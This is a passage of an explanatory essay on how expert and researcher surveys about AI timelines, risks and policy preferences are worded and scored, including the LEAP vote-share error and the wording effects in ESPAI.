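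Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the question and to how the report presented it. Some of the objections concerned the scenarios. Panelists had to choose the best match of three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that everything in that scenario had come true, but the report often left out this qualification. Bouchard also thought that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, and that offering it as the minimum could raise people's expectations. One of the report's authors accepted the first point and replied to the second that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

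A week later, Bouchard pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and this objection led to a correction. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. His chance could be 70% or 90%.

Bouchard also imagined a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted again. The real figure will be close to 0% or close to 100%, because volcanologists will know whether it has. A respondent who thinks there is a 51% chance of an eruption could answer 100%, the most likely result, or 51%, which will almost certainly be wrong.

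### What an answer of 23% could mean

The writer titotal, who publishes under that pseudonym, took up the argument and distinguished three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

LEAP asked experts to predict what share of them would give each answer. A footnote in the report described the question as asking for the most common answer, and the main text presented the results as if LEAP had asked about AI progress itself.

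To see how far apart the answers can be, titotal imagined an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and treats everything else as "not rapid". If progress is rapid, the expert expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it is not, the expert still expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid". The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = 36.1%.

So an expert who believes 23% should write 36%, at least if the organizers score the answer by squared error, as LEAP does for numerical estimates of this kind. Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so the best answer is the average of 20% and 90%, weighted by how likely each is.

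Under absolute error, which counts only the distance between the forecast and the result, the best answer is 20%. Raising the answer one point above 20% adds a point of error in the 77% of cases where progress is not rapid and removes a point in the other 23%. This increases the expected error for anyone who thinks rapid progress is less likely than not. Experts who put the chance of rapid progress at 1%, 23% and 49% would therefore all answer 20%, while an expert who put it at 51% would answer 90%.

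The head counts in titotal's post do not quite match these percentages. For a panel of 57, the post has 49 people choosing "rapid" in one case and 13 in the other, and its best answer under squared error is 20 people, or 35%. But 90% of 57 is about 51 people and 20% is about 11, so the weighted average is 20.6 people, or 36%. The best answer under absolute error is 11 people, as in the post.

The same reasoning solves the volcano puzzle. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 51 if scored by squared error and 100 if scored by absolute error. When everyone can see the outcome and agrees about it, the expected share of people who will say it happened equals its probability. The report's original wording would have been right if panelists had expected all their colleagues to recognize rapid progress if it happened, and none to see it if it didn't.

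Under any other view of the panel, a panelist's answer need not equal their own probability. If a panelist expects a share *a* of the panel to say "rapid" when it is true and a share *b* when it is false, an answer of *s* implies a personal probability of (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). The table applies this formula to an answer of 23%.

| Expected share saying "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Personal probability behind an answer of 23% |
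|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Nobody asked the panelists what they expected of their colleagues, so nobody can tell which row applies.

All this assumes that panelists answered the question they were asked, but titotal doubted that they did. The question appeared above more than two pages of scenarios, with no reminder at the end. One forecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The written reasons that Murphy and colleagues quote also read mostly like personal forecasts. One panelist explained a high number for "rapid" by giving a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Another wrote that the rapid scenario amounted to AGI, which they expected around 2030. In a rare exception, one panelist predicted that opinion would stay divided whatever AI could do, because AI systems would still fail in surprising ways.

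If most panelists did write down their own probabilities, the original "23% chance" happened to describe their views fairly. More likely, the average mixes personal probabilities with expected shares in unknown proportions.

### The authors' defense and the correction

Murphy and colleagues asked about votes because experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. If they do, a question about progress itself would have no agreed answer, and the organizers could neither reward good forecasts nor find out who had made them. A vote gives the organizers a result to score. But the same survey also asked for panelists' own probabilities that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of credit cards, electricity or the Industrial Revolution. The organizers told panelists that this question would never be scored, and offered prizes for the most thoughtful explanations instead.

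Ezra Karger, who worked on both reciprocal scoring and LEAP, told titotal that asking experts what other experts will say also separates a panelist's own views from the panel's. Suppose a stubborn panelist named Bob will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. His opinion about progress is useless, but he may still know what his colleagues will say, and the organizers can reward him for predicting it accurately. The question also holds everyone to the panel's idea of "rapid", so panelists with different definitions still forecast the same thing.

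In reply, titotal argued that one number cannot separate a panelist's view of AI progress from their view of the panel. A panelist who predicts that 50% will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognize this. Another may predict 50% because they expect the panel to answer at random, whatever happens. Karger's argument works if the aim is to forecast the vote, but readers of the report, including those who repeated the 23%, wanted to know how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

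A reader of titotal's post suggested a defense that the authors had not mentioned there. Researchers often ask people about the views of others because respondents may be embarrassed to state their own. An AI researcher who doesn't want to seem alarmist, or to embarrass an employer, might be franker when predicting colleagues' answers. This could matter for questions about extinction, but the pace of AI progress is a less sensitive subject, and the panelists were not shy in their written reasons.

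The two sides also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Karger said that each of the report's five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it, and that the error had no large effect on any of them. The criticism concerned one question of 18, and titotal agreed that it did not undermine the rest. But few of the other questions dealt with AI progress as a whole, and the institute had featured the result of this one in its announcement. Two other LEAP questions asked what percentage of the panel would agree with a statement, such as that made-up facts are still a serious weakness of AI systems. These are harder to misread, because the degree of agreement is what a reader would want to know.

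By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed the wording. According to the revised report, the average expert thinks that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, but an automatic summary in the comments below it still gives the figure as a 23% chance.

For future surveys, titotal recommended asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is, and adding at least one question that the organizers can score. For the scored question, panelists could estimate the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, or the share of the panel that would recognize rapid progress if it happened.

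### A vote on whether AGI exists

LEAP used a clearer question in its eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

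The survey defined AGI as an AI system that anyone can buy and that costs no more than five times as much as human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by the standards of 2025.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming a majority does agree by then, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

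The forecast years leave out the 20% chance that no majority agrees this century that AGI has arrived. Combining the medians gives an approximate overall probability of 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. In 2023, ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI, a harder milestone that includes physical work, by 2047. The ten-year gap could have many causes, including differences in the surveys' participants, dates and averaging methods, and the time a majority of experts might take to agree.

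The new question removes the confusion between a share and a probability. A majority either agrees or doesn't, so an answer of 80% can only be the chance that it will agree, and the organizers can score it like any other probability. The threshold also makes the answer less sensitive to minor disagreement on the panel. The expert in titotal's example expected 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if progress was rapid and 20% otherwise. Only 90% is a majority, so the expert would put the chance of a majority for "rapid" at 23%, the same as the chance of rapid progress.

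Panelists are forecasting what other people will say about AGI, so the same answer can reflect different beliefs about AGI itself. Suppose two experts each give an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will say AGI has arrived by 2100. The first thinks the majority has an 85% chance of recognizing AGI if it arrives by then, and a 10% chance of announcing it by mistake if it does not. This expert's own probability of AGI is 93%. The second thinks the panel is certain to recognize AGI but has a 40% chance of announcing it by mistake, which implies a probability of only 67%. The detailed definition should narrow such differences, but few panelists will be able to check an AI system against every non-physical occupation.

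They also have to guess who will be voting. For the 2030 question, the institute promised to recruit a similar panel if the current one was no longer available. A vote in 2050 or 2090 would depend largely on people who are not yet on the panel, many of whom are not yet researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute presented the finding under the heading "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", and a footnote describes the forecast date as the first year in which a commercial AI system outperforms top humans on most non-physical work. The heading and footnote both present a forecast of a vote as a forecast of AGI. This is a smaller step than treating 23% of the panel as a 23% chance, but it still assumes that the panel will be right.

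## The case for asking experts what they want

A government that knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe would still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose every expert agrees that the risk is 5% and that a five-year slowdown would cut it to 4%. The slowdown would also delay new medicines and cheaper goods. If *L* is how bad an expert considers the catastrophe and *C* is how bad she considers the delay, she should favor the slowdown when

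(0.05 − 0.04) × *L* > *C*,

which means she must think the catastrophe more than 100 times as bad as the delay. Ruth may put the ratio at a million, because she counts all the future people who would never be born. A colleague who cares mainly about people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for a cure, may put it at 50. They agree on every probability and disagree about the policy, and a survey that asked only for beliefs could not tell them apart.

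Governments can also use preference questions to learn which policies experts would support. A rule requiring companies to test their models will probably work better if the researchers who run the tests think it is worthwhile.

Experts' preferences about AI are worth knowing, but they are no substitute for the public's, because knowing how AI works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear. Experts also have careers and shares to protect. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) provides some evidence on whether these interests affect their preferences, from a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Only a quarter of them thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators first, and so did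 43% of researchers in industry, who had more reason to want looser rules. But researchers in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI.

### What AI researchers want

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of global AI progress over the following five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
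|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower. Respondents' expectations about AI don't fully explain these preferences. In the same survey, 68.3% thought HLMI was more likely to have good long-run effects than bad ones. If similar groups answered both questions, at least about 30% of respondents thought good effects were more likely but didn't prefer faster progress.

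The answers are weak evidence of support for any actual slowdown. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that a change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that less careful developers would catch up. Someone could prefer slower progress under this assumption and still oppose every slowdown a government is likely to propose. The options are also relative to the speed of progress in 2023, so a respondent who wanted somewhat faster progress then could want slower progress now without having changed their mind.

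Respondents agreed much more about safety research, which 70% thought society should prioritize more than it does. The survey defined it broadly, as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying threats to human survival. Such a broad definition lets people with different worries agree, but it also means the 70% may not agree on which research to fund. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a version with an extra example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models, and it made no significant difference to the answers.

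The question also let respondents ask for more of something without giving anything up, and they were less enthusiastic when they had to compare research problems. Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting advanced AI to do what people want and not just what they literally ask for. More than half of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Someone could consistently hold all these views if they thought that useful work on alignment has to wait for more advanced systems, or that the problem is too hard to be a good use of the next researcher's time.

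O'Donovan and colleagues asked about more specific choices. Two-thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, though the survey didn't define "open source". Respondents were keen on government funding for AI in healthcare and education and much less keen on military AI. The response rate was 7.6%, about half of ESPAI's, and the team offered no payment, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

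Near-unanimous agreement can be a product of a question's wording. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an older survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AGI developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. This statement is hard to disagree with, because a capability that doesn't justify a pause is arguably not sufficiently dangerous. Two experts could both agree with it and still disagree about which models warrant a pause.

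### Wanting a policy and expecting it

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked the same people belief and preference questions. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel. The probabilities in the table are medians from respondents who were given fixed dates. The other rows show how many agreed with each statement.

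| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such a system exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability that such a system exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Governments should regulate such systems now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 17% | 41% |
| Developers should start on safeguards now | 68% | 85% |

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between researchers' and the public's median forecasts of when these systems would arrive. But the two groups' preferences on regulation differed widely, which nobody could have predicted from the forecasts. Researchers split almost evenly on immediate regulation, with 40% against it, while the public favored it by a wide margin.

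Different beliefs about danger may explain part of the gap in preferences. The public was more likely than researchers to believe that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it (59% compared with 46%). A survey would need to ask about every relevant belief before the rest of the gap could be attributed to values.

Economists' answers about policy show even more clearly that preferences can differ from forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with 69 economists among the participants. The economists said whether they supported each of six policies, and estimated its effects and its chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. Their favorite was a program to retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation, which 71.8% supported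 and 19.9% opposed, but they gave it a 10% chance of adoption. A journalist who confused the level of support with the chance of adoption would misreport what economists want or what they expect.

The economists' support didn't follow closely from the effects they predicted, either. They expected a federal job guarantee to bring more people into the labor force than any other policy, but only 13.7% supported it. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on economic growth or the size of the labor force, but 62.3% supported it. Some saw the insurance as a way to keep society stable, a benefit that neither forecast covers.

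Even the institute's summary blurs the difference between forecasts and preferences. It describes universal basic income as the policy that economists viewed most negatively, and notes that they expected it to shrink the share of adults in the labor force by two percentage points. That was the worst forecast on this measure, but more economists opposed the job guarantee (56.8%) and a tax on computing power (45.9%) than a basic income (38.2%).

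People who work on AI safety can also give answers that look contradictory unless questions about what they expect are separated from questions about what they want. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. They also rated where their community should direct more or less effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for preventing a takeover by AI systems with unintended goals, slightly in favor of less effort, and +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power.

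Respondents may still have feared an AI takeover despite the low score, because the question asked about changes to current spending. Someone who thinks a danger is the greatest may believe it already gets its share. Respondents may also have read the question differently, some assuming a fixed budget and others a growing one. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more effort on AI takeover, and those who expected it later leaned toward less, so belief and preference were related in this case. However, the summit's organizers chose whom to invite, and the results describe only that group.

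### Questions that mix belief and preference

Many survey questions ask for a belief and a value judgment in a single answer. Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 ESPAI respondents a list of eleven possible developments and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

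Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance that terrorists will use AI to make a virus that kills millions. Her colleague is nearly certain that deepfakes will spread and expects them to do moderate harm. Both might choose "substantial". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a development could worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results cannot separate these reasons. The ranking therefore doesn't show that researchers consider deepfakes more harmful than engineered viruses, because they may only think deepfakes are more likely.

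O'Donovan and colleagues had the same difficulty with an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 11% of answers concerned malicious use, 9% misinformation, 7% jobs and only 3% existential risk. They present this as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive. They also criticize ESPAI for treating researchers as having special insight into the future, and argue that asking for probabilities reveals little about researchers' uncertainty and diversity.

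Respondents to their question did name worries that a forecasting survey would never list, including hype, loss of skills and the public's misunderstanding of AI. But the answers can't show that researchers consider extinction unlikely, because each person could name only one top worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median answer in ESPAI, might well be more worried about misinformation they see every day. ESPAI's individual answers also show a great deal of disagreement, which its headline averages hide. The two surveys asked different questions, and their results are compatible.

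Words such as "should" and "priority" are a sign that a question is at least partly about preferences. The NLP Community Metasurvey asked respondents whether they agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. A respondent who expects AGI in ten years might disagree because they think other specialists are better placed to study it. Another who thinks AGI is a century away might agree because they think the public is already anxious and researchers ought to have an answer. The number who agree is therefore a poor estimate of how many expect AGI soon.

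A preference can also rest on a belief about what will work. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some members may have given the direct pursuit of AGI lower priority because they feared AGI, and others because they thought the pursuit would waste money. Researchers could separate these groups with a follow-up question about what the field should do if current methods could produce AGI within ten years.

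### Whether hopes change forecasts

Asking about beliefs and preferences separately helps only if respondents can keep the two apart. Some people may deliberately skew a forecast to support a cause. Wishful thinking, in which wanting an outcome makes a person judge it more likely, is harder to detect because the person is sincere.

Psychologists have used packs of cards to test whether people's wishes affect their predictions. The experimenter tells participants what share of the cards is marked, then offers some of them money if a marked card comes up and makes others lose money if it does. Everyone then guesses whether the next card will be marked. Because participants know the odds and the experimenter decides who wants which result, any difference between the groups' guesses must come from what they want.

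In a 2007 review of experiments on wishful thinking, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people in these card studies tended to guess the result they wanted. They found much weaker evidence that wanting a result raised the probability people gave it. One plausible reason is that people who think the odds are even still have to pick a result, so a slight hope can decide their guess without changing their estimate of the odds.

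If this carries over to surveys, experts' hopes should distort their answers to yes-or-no questions about AI more than their stated probabilities. But unlike participants in a card experiment, who know how many cards are marked, experts don't know the odds of AGI by 2040, which leaves more room for hope or fear to influence their estimates.

The evidence on AI experts is limited. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This could be wishful thinking, but believing that AGI is inevitable could also lead people to favor speed, since they may see little point in waiting. Or enthusiasm for the technology could lead people to both opinions.

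Another result is hard to explain by simple wishful thinking. About 5% of the researchers who considered AGI inevitable gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Some of the firmest believers in AGI are evidently afraid of it. Fear might raise a person's estimate just as hope might, so we can't tell which way an expert's forecast is likely to be wrong just from knowing that they have strong feelings about AI.

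The large gap between economists' support for retraining and their 10% forecast doesn't prove that they were immune to wishful thinking either. Supporters might have said 12% on average and opponents 5%, and the group as a whole would still look realistic. Researchers would have to compare the forecasts of supporters and opponents. Even a clear difference would be only a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign who hopes for AGI, as they can assign who profits from a marked card in an experiment.

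### What an open letter can show

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". That day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signers with 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that there were more than 1,200 signers by the next day.

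The signatures express a narrow preference. The signers asked for the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this distinction, along with vague language about the dangers, allowed people with different views of the risk to sign.

The comments that thezvi collected from signers support this reading. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the world must coordinate a slowdown to survive. A colleague was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences. Another signer from the company did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Anyone who used the list to estimate how likely AI company employees consider a catastrophe would have to treat these three people as if they agreed.

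Readers also cannot tell from the list how common the preference is. In a rough count by Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, the signers made up 9.8% of the people who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn, 3.3% of those who listed OpenAI, and 1.9% of those who listed Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. Across the three, 1,095 of 26,259 employees had signed, or about 4%.

The 96% who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree. Some may have opposed the request, but others may have missed the announcement, disliked a phrase, avoided petitions on principle or worried about a manager's reaction. About a quarter of the signers on the first day stayed anonymous, which suggests that some supporters were reluctant to sign publicly. At Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, employees could instead have felt pressure to sign. If the LinkedIn figures are accurate, support across the whole group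 could be anywhere from 4% to nearly 100%. Not all the signers were experts on AI, since akrolsmir's copy of the list includes recruiters, an account executive and a content producer.

Surveys have missing answers too. ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, and 70% of respondents supported giving safety research higher priority. True support would be 0.15 × 70% = 10.5% if all nonrespondents disagreed, and 95.5% if they all agreed. On arithmetic alone, the survey is hardly better evidence than the letter.

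The survey's advantage over an open letter is how it selected people. Grace and colleagues invited everyone on a list they had drawn up in advance, kept the invitation neutral, and recorded answers on both sides, so researchers who opposed more safety work had about as much reason to take part as those who favored it. The organizers of a letter publish a position first and count only the people who agree with it. But they get hundreds of people with inside knowledge to state that position publicly under their own names, which an anonymous survey cannot do.

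Researchers can find out how widely a group shares the view in an open letter by asking a sample of that group whether they agree with its statement. Pollsters did this with a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the results. In polls, 70% of 1,001 US voters and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Among 89 people at a March 2026 Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 93% agreed before the talk began. But these people had chosen to attend, much as signatories choose to sign a letter, so their answers are weak evidence of how widely a larger group shares the view.

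## How far answers about belief move when the wording changes

Concluding that experts answer differently about their colleagues than about the future itself requires knowing how much answers about the future vary with the wording alone. Grace and colleagues found a 17-year gap between two groups who were both giving their own beliefs about HLMI. The gap between LEAP's forecast of a vote on AGI and ESPAI's date for HLMI is smaller, at ten years.

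### Tasks or occupations

HLMI is defined in terms of *tasks*. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked a separate, randomly chosen group about full automation of labor, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave the same chance by 2116.

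An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Anyone who believed both dates would expect a 69-year period in which machines could do everything a surgeon does but could not replace a surgeon. No respondent predicted this, because each person answered only one of the questions. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so it is very unlikely that the two groups held such different views by chance.

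Curve fitting didn't create the gap either. Adamczewski reports the median answers before any processing:

| | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
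| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People who answered in years gave a date for a 50% chance that was 50 years later for occupations than for tasks. People who answered in probabilities gave tasks a 30% chance within 20 years and occupations 2%. The curves may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because Grace and colleagues didn't ask the second group about anything more than 50 years away. That group's median answer for occupations at 50 years was only 10%, so the date at which it would reach 50% is mostly a guess extrapolated from the curve.

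Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the difference, but they point out that the questions differed in more than one word. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This could explain the difference if researchers expect a disaster that delays automation by decades. But the occupations group would have had to think of such a disaster without being prompted.

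The two groups also answered different questions beforehand. The occupations group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice (91 answers), ahead of jobs in science (77) and healthcare (56). Many respondents had therefore just been thinking about a job that they considered very hard to automate, often one close to their own.

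Each person in the HLMI group had been asked about roughly four narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a Taylor Swift hit. These came from a list of 39, most of which respondents expected AI to be able to do within ten years. If people used these examples to work out what "every task" meant, they would have pictured something much easier than replacing every surgeon. ESPAI's dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than its dates for any of the 39 tasks, which fits this explanation.

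Respondents may also have understood the key words differently. A task can sound like desk work with clear instructions, while a job includes physical work and unwritten responsibilities. Some people may have estimated when employers would automate every occupation, although both definitions included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. If many respondents read the questions in these ways, they were answering about different events, and the gap would partly reflect real opinions about robots or employers.

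The organizers could test whether the examples influence answers with data they already have. They assigned the tasks at random, so if examples matter, people who drew hard tasks should have given later dates for HLMI than people who drew easy ones. They could also ask one group about both tasks and occupations and see how many people notice the conflict.

ESPAI has a similar, smaller puzzle. Respondents gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years, but even odds of HLMI, which covers *every* task, within only 24. Most respondents who gave dates for HLMI had not been asked about the mathematics problem. They may not have had such problems in mind, or may not have counted them as tasks for human workers.

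### Years or probabilities

Tasks and occupations may be different events, but ESPAI also compared two ways of asking about the same event. Throughout the survey, half of respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. For HLMI, those who gave years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or about 2040, and those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057.

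The unprocessed medians show the same doubling, from 20 years to 40.

The same effect appeared in the first ESPAI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on that survey, calls the two formats logically equivalent, but they produced different answers on every prediction question and in the pilot studies. The effect also appears for a familiar job, so the vagueness of "every task" does not explain it. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. Among people who gave years, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner.

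Nobody has established why the two formats produce different answers. One possibility is that asking for the number of years until an event is 50% likely assumes that it will become 50% likely. Someone who doubts this has to object by writing "never", but in the other format they can write 0%. People without a date in mind may also choose round numbers, and the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years.

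Some respondents had trouble with the questions. Grace and colleagues removed answers from 196 people who said a milestone was less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, apparently because they treated the deadlines as mutually exclusive.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines differing answers from two groups. One format alone would have given a date near 2040, and the other a date near 2057. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveys of HLMI dates conducted before 2016 had used the format in which people give years. Their dates probably came out earlier than they would have under ESPAI's mix of formats, which affects comparisons between those surveys and ESPAI.

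To find out which format works better, researchers need to ask the same people questions with known answers in both formats. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes such a study of 1,147 members of the public. Over several surveys, each person answered 12 of the questions twice, once in each format. An ESPAI version of the study could use AI milestones due within a year or two.

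### One date from two questions

Adamczewski thinks ESPAI should report a single forecast that combines tasks and occupations. He treats them as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. The table compares his result with that of the original method, which he reran on the same data. In his rerun, the 50% date for occupations was 2110, compared with the published 2116.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
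|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski argues for combining the task and occupation results because readers will remember only one number anyway, and separate results let them choose the one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for tasks or occupations; six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A reader of this literature could easily believe that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people around 2047, without learning that an equally valid question in the same survey produced a date in the next century.

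The combined forecast's 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either tasks or occupations, although an average should fall between them. This is because Adamczewski also took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, which makes the group look more confident. The bottom row therefore reflects both this change and the one related to wording.

It is also unclear what the combined date, 2073, describes. If tasks and occupations mean different things to respondents, it is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski replies that ESPAI already averages answers given in years with answers given in probabilities, so anyone who objects to combining wordings should object to that too. But those two formats concern the same event, and tasks and occupations may not. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say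 that experts disagree.

His recommendation that nobody summarize the survey with a single year is better supported. He prefers to say that experts consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. But that range combines answers from people who were asked different questions, so part of its width comes from the wording.

### Three questions about extinction

Respondents gave these answers to ESPAI's three versions of its extinction question in 2023:

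| Version | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

One person could not sensibly give both of the first two medians as answers. If Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction because people lose control of AI, she must think there is at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI by any route, including cases in which AI does as it is told, such as by helping terrorists design a virus.

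People sometimes make the mistake of judging a specific case more likely than the general category that contains it. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had been active in social causes as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A specific story is easier to imagine than a general category, and survey respondents may likewise imagine a specific story when they read "human inability to control" AI but not when they read "future AI advances".

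But since each respondent saw only one version, ESPAI can't show that anyone made this mistake. The medians also exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When many people answer 5% and many others answer 10%, a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. In the loss-of-control group, about 340 of 661 people (51.4%) answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

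The means are better for checking whether any difference remains, because they don't jump in this way. They differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The 2022 survey had a similar gap, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general, although its groups were much smaller. The wording probably does have a real effect, but it is closer to three percentage points than to a doubling of the risk. Part of the effect could come from people who read the loss-of-control version as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control AI.

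Nearly all of the same people also answered a fourth question, and here the inconsistency was larger. Grace and colleagues asked them to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, in line with the other questions, but the mean was 9%, compared with about 16.6% across the three extinction questions.

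If anything, the 9% should have been the higher figure, because extinction is just one example of an extremely bad outcome and respondents were told to assume that HLMI would arrive. The question format is the most likely reason it was lower. Someone who would write 50% in an empty box may hesitate to do so when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as "mostly consistent", which is true of the medians, but a newspaper reporting the means could give almost twice the risk by choosing a different question.

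### Percentages or odds

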